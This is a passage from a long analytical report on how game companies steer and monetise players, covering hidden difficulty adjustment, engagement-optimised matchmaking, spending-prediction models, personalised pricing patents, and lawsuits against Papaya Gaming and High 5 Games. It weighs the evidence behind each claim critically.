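Netzer calls the result a "win-win strategy", and there is a good case for that. The most profitable policy in the trial gave players more wins for free, which is evidence against the belief that a company has to frustrate players to make them pay. If other companies find the same, they will have a financial reason to make games less annoying.

However, the software looked for people who had cut down their play and changed the game without telling them. Ascarza and colleagues present the lack of interruption as an advantage over discounts and notifications, which need a response from the customer. But it also means that players can't refuse a favourable board as they could a discount, because they don't know about it. People play less for many reasons, such as boredom, exams or a decision to quit, and a count of last week's rounds doesn't distinguish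 between them. The company had also arranged the run of wins that made players more willing to pay at gates, and it had put the gates there.

The trial doesn't show how many players were better off. It recorded play and purchases, and Columbia Business School's suggestion that players enjoyed themselves more is inferred from those records. An average of seven or eight cents makes serious financial harm to a typical player unlikely, but only about 4% of players in the data spent anything, so the average could include large sums spent by a few people. In a follow-up, researchers could ask players whether they were glad they had kept playing. They could also tell a random half of the players about the easier boards and check whether those players still came back.

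For most players, the treatment looks more helpful than harmful, but the method is more worrying. The company identified players who were losing interest, intervened without their noticing, and kept a holdout group to measure the effect. It could use the same method to test a change that made players worse off.

### Opponents chosen to keep people playing

In competitive games, the operator can change a player's chances of winning by choosing the opponent. Most matchmaking systems pair people of similar skill. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed engagement-optimised matchmaking, which pairs players to minimise the number who stop playing. Four of the researchers, all at EA, also worked on the difficulty system.

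For everyone waiting to play, the software looks for the set of pairs with the smallest total of:

c(i, j) + c(j, i)

Here c(i, j) is the chance that player i stops playing after a match with player j. The software first uses a skill rating to estimate the chances that i will win, lose or draw, then uses a churn model to estimate the chance that i stops after each outcome, given i's recent results. The opponent affects the calculation only by changing the likely result, so it doesn't include their personality or style of play.

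Chen and colleagues report how often players of one EA game stopped playing for at least seven days after different sequences of results.

| Previous two matches | Churn risk if the player wins the next one | Churn risk if the player loses the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses | about 2.65% | 5.1% |
| Two wins | 3.7% | 4.9% |

Suppose Ana and Ben are strong players who have each lost twice, while Cem and Dia are weaker players who have each won twice. Strong players beat weak ones 80% of the time, players of equal skill each win half the time, and there are no draws. Fair matchmaking pairs Ana with Ben and Cem with Dia, and the four churn risks add up to 16.35%. If the software pairs Ana with Cem and Ben with Dia, the total falls to 15.6%, so it chooses the unfair matches.

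Ana's and Ben's risks each fall from about 3.9% to 3.1%, because they will probably win. Cem's and Dia's each rise from 4.3% to about 4.7%. The software makes this match despite those increases because a win matters more to someone who has just lost twice. To Cem, the match would look like any other loss to a better player.

Fair matches are sometimes the best way to keep players from quitting. If churn depended only on the next result, pairing equally skilled players would be the best policy when two draws led to fewer departures than a win and a loss, and the worst when they led to more. If results didn't affect churn, no pairing method would do better than random pairing.

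The evidence for EOMM comes from a simulation. Chen and colleagues used 36.9 million one-against-one matches by 1.68 million players from the first half of 2016 to estimate players' skills and train a model to predict which players would stop playing for at least eight hours. They then drew groups of 100 to 500 simulated players from these records, paired them by several methods, and repeated this 10,000 times for each group size.

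With 300 simulated players, EOMM kept an average of 157.5 playing and skill-based matching kept 156.05, a difference of about 0.9%. With 100 players, EOMM did slightly worse than skill-based matching. The paper also gives a figure of 15% more players after 20 rounds of matches, but this was calculated by compounding an average gain of 0.7% per round and was not observed even in the simulation.

A more basic problem is that the test used the same churn model to choose the pairs and to determine which simulated players left, so it couldn't expose mistakes in that model. The model was trained on ordinary matches, where people who lose three in a row may differ from people who win three in a row in ways that also affect whether they stay. Only a randomised trial with real players could measure how many would stay if the operator arranged a win.

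Researchers have continued to work on the idea. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* treats matchmaking as a series of decisions, because each result changes the player's record. *EnMatch*, from researchers at the Chinese company NetEase, tries to increase engagement while keeping matches fair. Runge warns developers that players may see matchmaking experiments as unfair. This gives companies a reason to be careful about running them, and perhaps also to keep quiet about them.

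Chen and colleagues point out that an operator could target something other than churn, such as spending. Patents describe matchmaking designed to sell items, and court records cover arranged wins and losses at the games company Papaya.

### Steering the story

A drama manager is software that decides what happens next in an interactive story. Thue (2015) reviews such systems alongside dynamic difficulty adjustment. PaSSAGE labels players as fighters or other types and triggers events that should suit them. A drama manager could also steer players towards a choice that the designer wants them to make. It might have a character who once saved the player's life ask for a favour, or hide options that don't suit the designer.

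As with sales offers, a test of such steering needs a group of players who get no appeal. To find out whether a player model adds anything, researchers would also need a group who get one of the available appeals at random. If 70% of players enter a castle after an appeal chosen to suit them, and 70% also enter after a random one, matching the appeal to the person made no difference. Even a large effect might not carry over to purchases, because following a character into a castle costs no money.

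### The lawsuit over Electronic Arts' patent

Some players had long suspected EA of manipulating their matches, mainly in Ultimate Team, a mode in its sports games in which people build a team from packs of player cards. The packs are loot boxes, and the better cards are rarer. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Lawsuit alleging FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' shenanigans has been dropped*, a common theory among fans of the football game FIFA was that EA made good teams underperform so that their owners would buy more packs.

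EA owned a patent on adjusting difficulty. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* dates it to May 2019 and describes software that selects a seed value to change a level, much as the system in the puzzle game did. In November 2020, three players brought a class action in California, *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020). They alleged that hidden adjustments dictated or strongly influenced the results of Ultimate Team matches, so people who bought packs did not get the advantage they had paid for. They said disappointed buyers would then buy more packs, in what they called a self-perpetuating cycle.

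Game Informer's *EA Sports Lawsuit Alleges FIFA 21 Difficulty Is A Deliberate Push* (2020) quotes the suit's claim that EA's technologies use "heuristic prediction and intervention" to influence outcomes. The same phrase appears in the summary of Xue and colleagues' paper, but it describes the older approach they wanted to improve on. They ran their own test in a single-player puzzle game and found no change in revenue, so the paper lends little support to a claim about selling card packs in a football game.

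PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped* reports that the plaintiffs dropped their class action against EA on 11 February 2021. EA says in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it had given them detailed technical information and let them speak to its engineers. It adds that the patented technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be", and that it wouldn't use such technology to give anyone an advantage or disadvantage in online multiplayer games. GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped* notes that EA still faced two other class actions over claims that its loot boxes broke gambling laws.

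No court ruled on whether the allegation was true, but the plaintiffs would have had good reason to continue if the engineers' answers had supported them, so their withdrawal is fair evidence that Ultimate Team had no such system. But in its statement, EA did not deny adjusting difficulty in single-player mobile games, which its own researchers had described in print, and it did not mention choosing opponents to reduce churn.

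Players could not have settled the question from their own results. In evenly matched games with no draws, a player has a 1 in 64 chance of losing the next six. Among a million players, that would happen to about 15,600 by luck alone, and any of them might reasonably suspect that the game was rigged against them. To find out, they would need the company's code or its records of how it set up each match.

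## Spending prediction, personalised offers and the patents behind them

Game companies try to predict which players will pay, how much each will spend in total and when each will leave. These forecasts help them decide how much to spend on advertising, which offers to show and whom to try to win back. But in one well-documented game, a single well-chosen price would have earned almost as much as a separate price for each player. Companies have nevertheless patented ways to personalise offers and prices.

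### How companies predict spending

An analyst picks a cut-off, such as the end of a player's first week. Anything the game logged before then can be an input, including sessions played, levels passed, shop visits, past purchases, country and type of phone. The model learns to predict what the player did after the cut-off, which is called the label. The analyst trains the model on former players, whose later behaviour is already in the log, and applies it to current ones.

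| Prediction | A possible label | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Whether the player pays for anything in the next 30 days | Choosing which offer to show |
| Lifetime value | How much revenue the player brings in over six months | Deciding how much to pay for advertising that attracts similar players |
| Churn | Whether the player stays away for the next seven days | Choosing whom to tempt back with a gift or an easier level |

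The simplest models add up the inputs with different weights. Some split players into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, and others use a neural network to find patterns in the order of events. *Predicting User Pay Conversion Intention Based on Stacking Ensemble Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined several models to predict who would start paying in a free-to-play game. In stacking, each model makes a prediction, and a further model learns how much weight to give each one.

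The system classified 90.88% of cases correctly. Its AUC was 0.96, so if you picked one payer and one non-payer at random, it would give the payer the higher score 96% of the time. The weakest model tested would do so about 85% of the time.

These results look better than they would in a live game. Li and colleagues also report an F1 score of 90.71%, which combines the share of payers a model finds with the share of its picks who pay. If that score refers to payers, as is usual, the two percentages imply that about half the cases in the test were payers. In a live free-to-play game, payers may make up 5% of players or less.

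Suppose a company applies a model like this to 1,000 players, of whom 50 will pay. If the model finds 91% of the payers and wrongly flags 9% of the others, it flags about 45 payers and 86 non-payers, so only about a third of the flagged players will pay. A model that predicted nobody would pay would be right about 95% of the players but would find none of the payers.

The same problem makes it hard to judge a claim by Yodo1, the company behind the mobile game Transformers: Earth Wars. *Pay to Play*, a law review article (Sigmon, 2021), relays reports that one player spent more than $150,000 in the game. Yodo1 reportedly fed two and a half years of data on play and spending into a model that identified potential "whales" with about 87% accuracy. That would be a remarkable result if 87% of the players it picked became heavy spenders, but it would mean very little if the model sorted 87% of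 all players correctly, because heavy spenders are so rare. Sigmon cites a 2014 industry report in which 0.15% of players accounted for half of all mobile game purchases.

### Lifetime value and rare heavy spenders

Companies care about lifetime value partly because they have to pay to attract players. *Predicting Customer Lifetime Value in Free-to-Play Games* (2022) reports that Apple's App Store alone offered about 816,000 games in November 2018. A company that knows a new player's lifetime value can work out how much it can afford to pay for the advertisement that brings them in.

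Since most players never pay, an analyst can split the estimate of a player's spending into two parts:

expected spending = P(pays) × E[spending | pays]

A player with a 4% chance of paying, who would spend $50 on average if they did, has an expected value of $2. The amount a paying player will spend is much harder to estimate than the chance of paying, because a few people spend so much. Suppose that out of 10,000 new players, 9,600 pay nothing, 399 pay $10 each and one pays $15,000. The average is about $1.90, but without the one heavy spender it would be 40 cents. If the company paid $1 in advertising for each new player, its profit would depend entirely on that person. This gives companies a strong reason to look for likely heavy spenders early.

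### Why these models don't measure responsiveness

Purchase and lifetime-value models learn from what players did, so they estimate players' propensity to spend. The players with the highest scores may not be the ones an offer would sway. A company can still use the forecasts to plan its budget or choose whom to include in an experiment. To estimate an offer's effect, it would need an uplift model, such as the one in *Multi-Treatment Multi-Task Uplift Modeling*.

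Yodo1's chief executive, Henry Fong, seems to have claimed more than his data showed. According to Sigmon, he told a conference that 85% of the game's paying players were still playing after 30 days, and that "once they start spending, they don't leave". He thought they wanted to protect their investment. That may be true of some, but people who already love a game and plan to keep playing are also more likely to spend money on it. To find out whether paying keeps people in the game, Yodo1 would have to randomise something that leads people to pay, such as a starter discount, and compare how long players who got it and players who didn't kept playing.

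These models also don't show whether a purchase is good for the player. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that their model can't predict whether someone will spend irrationally.

### Experiments with promotions and discounts

One seller of a free-to-play game tested whether temporary sales were worth running. It randomly switched promotions on for some groups of new players and off for others, then tracked both for half a year. The promotions increased revenue and the share of players who paid. The trial found no evidence that players waited for the next sale or took low prices as a sign of poor quality, though both were plausible risks. It measured how new players responded to a programme of sales on average, which doesn't require a profile of anyone, and it doesn't show whether the extra buyers were glad they bought.

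Quantity discounts also work without a profile of the player. Everyone sees the same price list, and players sort themselves by how many coins they buy, paying less per coin when they buy more. Levitt, List and colleagues ran a very large experiment with such discounts at King Digital Entertainment, the maker of Candy Crush Saga. *Price Discrimination and Big Data* (Pape, Helmers and colleagues, 2021) describes the gains from that experiment as limited.

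### One price or a price for each player

Pape and colleagues studied the more ambitious idea of using a game's data about each player to set a personal price. Their data covered 292,179 people who installed a mobile puzzle game on Apple devices over six days in 2013, and followed each of them for 15 days. The rules were much like those in Ascarza and colleagues' trial. Players could open locked gates by buying a key for 70 coins (about $1), inviting friends on Facebook or collecting enough stars for good play. About a quarter of players reached the first gate, at level 40.

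Every key had the same list price, but players faced different effective prices because some had spent some of their 70 free coins on extra moves or lives before the first gate. A player who arrived with 30 coins left needed 40 more, so the researchers counted 40 as that player's effective price.

The researchers couldn't just compare players who faced high and low effective prices, since someone who spends coins early may be keener on the game. Instead, they relied on the fact that the game deals each board at random. A player who narrowly fails a level has an extra reason to spend coins on finishing it, so they counted how often each player's score fell less than 5% short of the target. After allowing for skill, they treated these near misses as random events that encouraged players to spend coins and so raised the effective price they faced at the gate.

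The company had also randomly assigned about 16% of players to meet their first gate at level 20 instead of level 40. If players planned ahead, those who learned about the gates early should have saved coins or replayed old levels for more stars. They did neither to any noticeable extent, so the researchers could treat each gate as a separate decision.

Finally, they used their model of demand to simulate different prices for 43,660 players. An extra key costs nothing to produce, so they treated revenue as profit.

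| Pricing rule | Average effective price, in coins | Revenue per player | Increase over actual pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's actual pricing | 35.6 | $0.011 | – |
| 70 coins for everyone, with no free coins | 70 | $0.022 | 94% |
| Best single price for everyone | 45 | $0.049 | 340% |
| Prices by average income in the player's country | 44.5 | $0.049 | 341% |
| Prices by the player's skill | 44.5 | $0.049 | 344% |
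| A separate price for each player | 45.2 | $0.050 | 347% |

The best single price would have more than quadrupled the company's profit compared with its actual pricing. Setting a separate price for each player would have added less than 2% to that profit. The company could have done better by charging all players the same price at each gate but varying the price between gates, which raised profit by 359% in another simulation. Prices that varied by both player and gate raised it by 368%.

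The huge gain from a single price largely reflects how poor the original pricing was. The game was only about three months old, and effective prices were so spread out that nearly every player must have faced one close to either 0 or 70 coins. Players who still had their free coins paid nothing, and those who had spent them faced a price that put most people off. A price of 45 coins, payable only in real money, would have earned something from the first group and lost fewer of the second.

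### Why profiling added so little

Profiling showed that less skilled players, identified from their first 20 rounds, were less sensitive to price, as were players from richer countries. The company could therefore have learned something about responsiveness to price just by watching people play, but it would have earned little from this because the best price was similar for almost everyone. In the simulation, the separate prices typically differed from their average by only about five coins.

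For example, two hypothetical players might differ greatly in how likely they are to buy a key, but both lose interest once the price gets much above 45 coins.

| Price in coins | Chance that player A buys | Expected coins from A | Chance that player B buys | Expected coins from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35% | 10.5 | 12% | 3.6 |
| 45 | 30% | 13.5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 60 | 3% | 1.8 | 1% | 0.6 |

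A is worth three times as much to the company as B, but the best price for both is 45 coins, so even a perfect profile would not change what the company charges either of them. Profiling is profitable only when it leads a company to treat people differently and that treatment earns more than the profile costs.

The simulation also shows that players can lose out without any profiling. Economists measure a customer's gain from a purchase as what it is worth to them minus what they pay. Compared with the actual pricing, players lost an average of 3.7 cents of this gain under the best single price and 3.8 cents under personal prices. Almost all of that money went to the company.

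Pape and colleagues give good evidence that profiling individual players isn't always profitable, but the company never charged the simulated prices, so the figures depend on the model of demand. They also treat the company as a monopolist, and the game had no advertising at the time. A company that earned money from advertisements might charge less for keys to keep people playing.

The type of product matters more. A key cost about $1, and the simulation covered only three gates, so nobody could spend thousands of dollars on keys. Loot boxes and social casino chips have no such limit. A company selling those could gain much more by finding the few people who would keep buying, but Pape and colleagues' data can't show how much.

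They also tested only prices. Knowing a player might be more useful for timing an offer or deciding whom to help. In Ascarza and colleagues' trial, for example, past spenders brought in much more added revenue than average. Results also differ between industries. Pape and colleagues cite work by Dubé and Misra that found substantial gains from personalised pricing at a digital recruiting firm.

Personal pricing also risks angering customers. Amazon once tried charging people different prices for the same DVDs based on their past purchases, and met fierce resistance. When personal pricing adds only 2%, even a small backlash could wipe out the gain.

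### How King and colleagues chose and judged 13 patents

Patents show what kinds of personalisation companies have considered. *Unfair play?* (King, Delfabbro and colleagues, 2019) reviewed some of them. The researchers searched Google Patents for documents containing both "microtransaction", meaning a small in-game purchase, and "game", and found 429 results. They removed 401 after reading the titles, mostly because those patents dealt with technical matters such as payment security. They then dropped 15 that closely resembled others, which left 13.

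King and colleagues summarised each patent, described what a player would experience and noted the sales methods involved. These included exploiting player data, disclosing little about the product, triggering offers based on players' behaviour and manipulating prices. Twelve of the 13 patents described collecting data on players to tailor offers to them. The team concluded that some of the systems could be called unfair or exploitative. They also found that the companies' terms of use generally ruled out refunds and gave virtual currency no value.

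The review is a useful catalogue but a poor guide to the industry as a whole, because the mobile games company Kabam owned nine of the 13 patents. Activision owned two, and NetEase and Aftershock had one each. King and colleagues also used the label "exploitation of player data" broadly, applying it to a short-lived offer for newcomers that many retailers would consider an ordinary promotion. They worked from documents, so they had no evidence about whether any player was harmed.

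### Activision's matchmaking patent

Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, applied for its best-known patent on player spending in 2015 and received it in October 2017. The main claim of *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games* covers four steps:

1. The software finds an item that a player doesn't have but may want, judging by the player's recorded preferences or by how useful the item would be on a particular level.
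2. It finds a second player who has the item.
3. It puts the two into the same game session, because one may want the item and the other has it.
4. It updates the first player's profile to show whether they bought the item.

The summary gives the example of matching a junior player with an expert. The junior may want to copy the expert by getting the same weapon. According to Sigmon, the patent also describes how the software can place a player who has just bought an item in a session where that item is highly effective, which makes the purchase feel like a good one.

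Sigmon sums up the method as making matches difficult until the player pays. That goes beyond the main claims, which require only that one player may want the item and the other has it, and don't specify whether the two are opponents or teammates. A weaker player matched with an expert may well lose, but the method could also work through admiration or envy.

The fourth step would build a record of how each player reacted to seeing other people's equipment. This record alone wouldn't show how much seeing the equipment sways a player, because the software picks items the player probably already wants. If Activision also matched some of these players at random, it could learn which kinds of player are most swayed by what others have.

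After the patent became public, Activision told Game Informer that a research team working separately from its game studios had filed it as an exploratory patent, and that it "has not been implemented in-game" (Gwaltney, 2017, *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*). Bungie, the developer of Destiny, said its game had none of this functionality, according to GameSpot's *Activision Clarifies Its Patent For Encouraging Microtransactions*. Nothing in the patent contradicts these statements, but they date from 2017 and so aren't evidence of what any company did later.

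### NetEase's patent and Kabam's

As King and colleagues describe it, the system in NetEase's patent collects data on payments and play and sorts players into payment levels. It then looks for non-payers who otherwise behave like payers and shows them offers at the price level those payers accept. For example, if players who join a guild and log in every evening tend to buy $5 packs, a non-payer with the same habits would be offered one.

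This is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that people who play alike will respond to prices alike. The non-payer already differs from the others in one important way, by not paying, perhaps because they have less money or a rule against spending on games.

One Kabam patent describes raising the price of a bundle for players who are less sensitive to the cost of items they enjoy. This is much like Pape and colleagues' separate prices, and their results suggest it may earn little on cheap items. Another describes a special shop open only to people whose past spending passes a threshold, much like an automated VIP programme. Sigmon quotes that patent's aim of not missing a chance "to extract additional value from users inclined to spend relatively more money".

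A third Kabam patent sets targets for a player's balance of virtual gems. The player might earn a premium item by holding 3,000 gems within 48 hours, which they can do by buying gems with real money. The next target might reward them for holding no more than 1,000, so they have to spend what they just bought. King and colleagues connect this to people's dislike of losing what they already have. Of the patents described here, this one comes closest to a method of manipulation, because the second target gives the player a reason to use up a purchase that the first encouraged.

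Other patents focus on when to make an offer. Sigmon describes one that covers offering a useful item to a player who has repeatedly run into the same difficulty. Activision's other patent in the review covers personalised messages, and losing a set number of games in a row can trigger them. Players may most want help after a losing streak, but they may also be least able to think clearly about the price then. A company could test this by sending the same offer at random either straight after a losing streak or the next day, and comparing purchases and later regret.

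### What a patent proves

A patent shows that someone designed a method in enough detail to file for one, and it is good evidence that people at the company, or at an earlier owner of the patent, considered the method worth protecting. It doesn't show that any game used the method. Companies also file patents to block competitors or sell licences, and many ideas never leave the research department. Psychology of Games' *Patently Worrisome In-Game Offers* also distinguishes between having thought a great deal about a method and using it.

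A patent also doesn't show that a method works. An applicant in the United States has to explain how to carry out an invention, but doesn't have to run a trial showing that it increases sales. NetEase could patent its way of choosing offers without knowing whether the offers would persuade anyone. A patent isn't a sign of ethical approval either. American law once barred patents on inventions considered immoral, but Sigmon describes that doctrine as dead and argues against reviving it for video games.

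The lack of a patent doesn't prove that a method is unused, either. King and colleagues note that companies often avoid patents to keep their methods secret, and that developers frequently copy each other. A method could therefore be common in games even if its owner never used it.

Players could detect some of these systems much more easily than others. Two friends can compare prices by looking at each other's screens. But one of Kabam's patents covers mystery boxes whose odds depend on how much a player has spent, which is much harder to check. Suppose one friend has a 2% chance of a rare item in each box and the other has a 1% chance. After 100 boxes each, the friend with the better odds would still have a 13% chance of having found nothing, and the other would have a 63% chance of having found at least one. They would probably attribute any difference in their results to luck.

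## Court records and reporting on the targeting of heavy spenders

Players rarely see the records that would show how a game company treated them. A lawsuit can bring those records out, because each side can demand the other's internal documents. The most reliable evidence is a judge's ruling or an undisputed fact, followed by evidence shown to a jury, which the other side had a chance to answer. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, and journalists depend on whoever is willing to talk to them.

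### Papaya's arranged wins and losses

The best-documented case concerns Papaya Gaming, which makes mobile games such as Solitaire Cash. Players pay an entry fee to join a tournament and compete for cash prizes. Papaya told them that the games were fair and skill-based, and that it had "no vested interest" in who won. Its competitor Skillz sued in 2024. In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*, Judge Denise Cote (2025) wrote that neither side disputed that Papaya had used bots in its tournaments from 2019 until at least November 2023.

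"Liquidity" bots filled empty places so that a tournament could finish quickly. "Tailored" bots fixed the result for one person, in sessions where every opponent was a bot. According to an internal document, the aim was "to guarantee a specific outcome (win/lose/specific rank)".

The law blog post *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* quotes at length from Cote's opinion of July 2026. According to the trial evidence, tailored bots operated in more than 630 million tournaments, about a quarter of the 2.6 billion that Papaya hosted from 2021 to 2024. With one human in each of these tournaments, that averages about 57 for each of Papaya's roughly 11 million players. Over half the players entered at least one tournament designed to make them lose, and about two-thirds entered at least one designed to make them win.

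Papaya could give a win to a player on a losing streak to motivate them to keep entering tournaments. Skillz also alleged that players would lose after winning too much, according to Mondaq's *Undisclosed use of bots in allegedly skill based game*. In her July opinion, Cote described the evidence in the light most favourable to Skillz, as judges do when the losing side challenges a jury's verdict.

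Papaya's technology was simple. Its bots didn't play the game; they were scores that its algorithms chose, with usernames and profiles attached. To arrange a win, the software only had to keep the other scores below the player's. The rule for choosing whom to help could also be simple, such as "after five losses in a row, give a win" (the number is invented). Such a rule needs the player's recent results, but no personality test or prediction of spending. Chen and colleagues' proposal for engagement-optimised matchmaking also favoured players who had just lost, but it could only improve their odds by matching them with a weaker human opponent.

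Most players received an arranged result at some point, so Papaya can't have reserved these results for a small group of unusually vulnerable people. Anyone can have a losing streak. A player who finishes in the top three of a fair 20-player tournament 15% of the time has about a one in five chance of going ten tournaments without a top-three finish.

There is much better evidence of why Papaya arranged wins than of whether the wins worked. One of Papaya's experts testified that the number of tournaments fell by only 20% after the company turned off the bots. Cote took this as a sign that Papaya was still benefiting from the player base it had built with them. It could also mean that the bots had always had little effect on how often people played. The fall can't show whether the arranged wins worked, because Papaya removed both kinds of bot and other things may have changed at the same time.

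### Who gained from the bots

Papaya argued that it made less money in sessions with bots, because bots don't pay entry fees, and that the bots increased the total prize money human players received. The first point is plausible, but Papaya could still have had a financial interest in who won. In an invented example, 20 people each pay $1 to compete for a $10 first prize. If the company replaces 19 of them with bots, it collects $1 instead of $20, but it loses $9 if the one human wins and keeps the $1 if a bot does.

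According to the July opinion, Papaya advertised that it had awarded $6.7 billion in prizes but paid customers only about $2 billion. The company could therefore use a few real wins to keep people entering while it credited most of the advertised prize money to bots.

Players asked whether their opponents were human. Papaya told complaining customers more than 200 times that it did not use bots, and it closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions. Its co-founder wrote that one of them "smells like trouble". Cote also cites evidence that executives made the bots' profiles look more human so that fewer players would notice them. Papaya's corporate witness called the denials an unfortunate mistake by a customer-support contractor, and the executives invoked their right to remain silent.

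Papaya also argued that bots are so common in the industry that players fully expect them. Skillz's expert tested this by surveying 400 people. After reading a description assembled from Papaya's public statements, 60% thought that only humans took part.

In a second survey by Skillz's expert, 66.8% of those asked said they would probably stop playing if some opponents turned out to be bots. When he asked instead about having to wait an hour for the result, 54.8% said they would probably stop. The presence of bots therefore mattered to players, but the difference is only 12 percentage points. DWO's *Skillz v. Papaya* repeats the 66.8% figure without this comparison. The expert asked only about playing against bots, and people might object more strongly to an opponent whose score the company had chosen to make them lose.

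### What the Papaya judgment decided

On 23 April 2026, a jury awarded Skillz, a competitor of Papaya, $420 million in damages, which Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* describes as the largest award ever under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. Judge Cote upheld the verdict in July. She also ordered Papaya to give up $719 million in profits, which Skillz can take instead of the damages, according to Regulatory Oversight. She refused to double it. The award does not compensate the players whose results Papaya arranged.

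The legal wrong was false advertising. Skillz asked for an order forbidding Papaya to use bots, but Cote refused on 29 July because the case was about what Papaya had told people, not about bots as such. The judgment therefore doesn't forbid a company to give a discouraged player an easy win, but it makes doing so very expensive if the company promises a fair contest of skill.

Papaya might not have been able to run the same business openly. Cote wrote in 2025 that disclosing the bots might have exposed it to gambling regulation and cut off its access to app stores and payment processors. Perkins Coie writes that the jury accepted the theory that hidden bots can turn a legal game of skill into illegal gambling. But the jury found Papaya liable for false advertising and deceptive practices, and it could reach that verdict without deciding whether the tournaments were gambling.

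Papaya admitted to using bots but said they served other purposes, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Jury Awards Mobile Game Company $420 Million in Lost Profits*. That explanation is believable for the liquidity bots but hard to reconcile with documents that describe a type of bot meant to fix one person's result.

### High 5 and players who said they were addicted

The case against High 5 Games involves a more serious accusation, that the company kept selling to people who had told it they were addicted. The company made two social casinos, High 5 Casino and High 5 Vegas. In a class action that began in 2018, customers in Washington State sued to recover money they had spent on virtual coins.

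The customers won on liability in *Larsen v. PTT, LLC* in June 2024. Judge Tiffany Cartwright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled that the two apps were illegal gambling under state law. Players can't exchange the coins for money, but she followed an earlier appeals court ruling that coins count as a "thing of value" because they let someone keep playing. Players bet the coins on a random outcome, hoping to win more, so the games met the state's definition of gambling.

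High 5 argued that any injury was avoidable because nobody had to pay. It said the apps regularly gave out free coins and players could open any number of new accounts to get more. Cartwright ruled that the practice was unfair whether or not players had a choice, because High 5 was running illegal gambling. Her ruling didn't depend on how High 5 treated addicts or on whether it profiled anyone.

The order does describe two simple rules the apps used to respond to individual players. One was a "low coin upsell", a message inviting players to buy more coins when they were running out and might badly want to continue. The other was a "VIP bonus" of free coins, which rewarded players for how often they played or how much they bet.

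The plaintiffs' lawyers, Tousley Brain Stephens, alleged in their *Plaintiff's Trial Brief* (2025) that internal documents showed High 5 ignoring warnings that it was targeting "vulnerable, self-identified gambling addicts". They described messages from customers in financial trouble who begged the company to stop, and said High 5 went on tracking and targeting the high spenders it called "whales". According to the brief, a small number of users made most of the purchases, with dozens of people each spending more than $10,000 and a handful more than $100,000.

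In February 2025, a jury awarded the players $24.9 million, including nearly $18 million for their losses and about $7 million in additional "enhanced" damages that Washington law allows. Edelson's *Nearly $25 Million Verdict Follows Landmark Court Ruling* (2025), a press release from another of the plaintiffs' law firms, describes trial evidence that a woman told High 5 she was addicted and needed it to close her account, and that the company instead lured her back with free coins.

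If that account is accurate, High 5 didn't need a model to find out that she was vulnerable, because she had told the company. How the coins reached her would still matter. An employee may have read her message and decided to tempt her, which would be deliberate exploitation. If software instead sent coins to every customer who stopped playing, the company would have failed to act on a clear warning, although the effect on her could be the same.

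The press release warrants some caution because it differs from the brief that both firms had filed less than four weeks earlier. Edelson writes in the release that many members of the class lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the brief mentioned only a handful who spent more than $100,000. Edelson also describes "whales" as people addicted to gambling away large sums, whereas the brief defines them as high spenders, which fits the industry's usual meaning. If High 5's staff used the word in the same way as the brief, a message about targeting whales would show that they were pursuing high spenders, but not necessarily people with an addiction.

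High 5 contends that players bought coins willingly and accepted the risk, according to Jurimatic's *Rick Larsen, et al vs. PTT, LLC*. Before the trial, it also planned to argue that it had acted in good faith and reasonably believed its conduct was proper. Edelson reports that the company told the jury it believed it had done nothing wrong.

The enhanced damages don't necessarily mean the jury found that High 5 preyed on addicts. Washington courts also use such damages to deter and punish violations generally, and the amount doesn't show which evidence influenced the jury. *High 5 Can't Undo Jury's $7M Enhanced Damages, Class Says* (Lamm, 2025) reports that the players later described the damages as such a finding. Cartwright refused to cancel or reduce them in June 2025, according to *High 5 Can't Slash $7M Enhanced Damages In App Case* (Morse, 2025). She ruled that the jury could properly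 decide the amount and that it was within the legal limits.

### VIP managers at Zynga and other companies

VIP programmes put a person between the company's data and the player. The fullest account of one is a January 2026 New York Times article, which also appeared in The Star as *The secretive VIP programmes that keep gamers spending*. It describes the programme at Zynga, the publisher of FarmVille and the Custom Street Racing games, largely through Gemma Doyle, who helped build it and has since left the industry. Zynga didn't respond to the newspaper, and its owner, Take-Two Interactive, declined to comment.

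Zynga's account managers keep detailed files on their players. They record whether someone would rather solve puzzles alone, compete or make friends, as well as past complaints and life events such as a sick pet or a wedding. Each manager has to contact at least 125 players a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than four minutes per player, so managers probably rely heavily on the notes to make the contact feel personal.

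Doyle told the newspaper that she knew the programme was working when she overheard an employee persuading a VIP not to quit a game. The employee said "we're not getting divorced over this" and reminded the player how long they had been together. This is direct evidence of someone using a personal relationship to change a player's decision, but it is a single anecdote, and Doyle doesn't explain why the player wanted to leave. Talking someone out of quitting over an annoying update is ordinary customer service, but the same words would have worked against the player's interests if the player had been trying to stop overspending.

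A manager who knows from the files that a player's pet is ill might send only a kind message, or might choose that week to send an offer. The article gives no evidence that Zynga timed offers this way, or that it ranked players by how easily they gave in.

A place in the programme doesn't always depend on heavy spending. Beverly Hamilton, a retired teacher who typically spends $20 a month on FarmVille games, has been a VIP for five years. She values the quick help with technical problems and won $15,000 in one of Zynga's prize draws. Another player interviewed had spent between $40,000 and $50,000 on mobile games since 2016, but no company had courted him as a VIP, so VIP treatment can't explain his spending. He compared the games to an opium den and feared that his wife would leave him if she found out.

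Other companies select VIPs differently. Papergames, the developer of Love and Deepspace, has tiers that require players to spend from roughly $700 to more than $14,000. Scopely runs an invitation-only club for Monopoly Go!. Riot Games also courts long-standing players who are influential on forums and social media. King, which makes Candy Crush Saga, told the newspaper that it doesn't use VIP programmes. A company can apply a spending threshold without any theory about the customer's psychology, and Kabam's patent on a special shop for big spenders used the same sort of rule.

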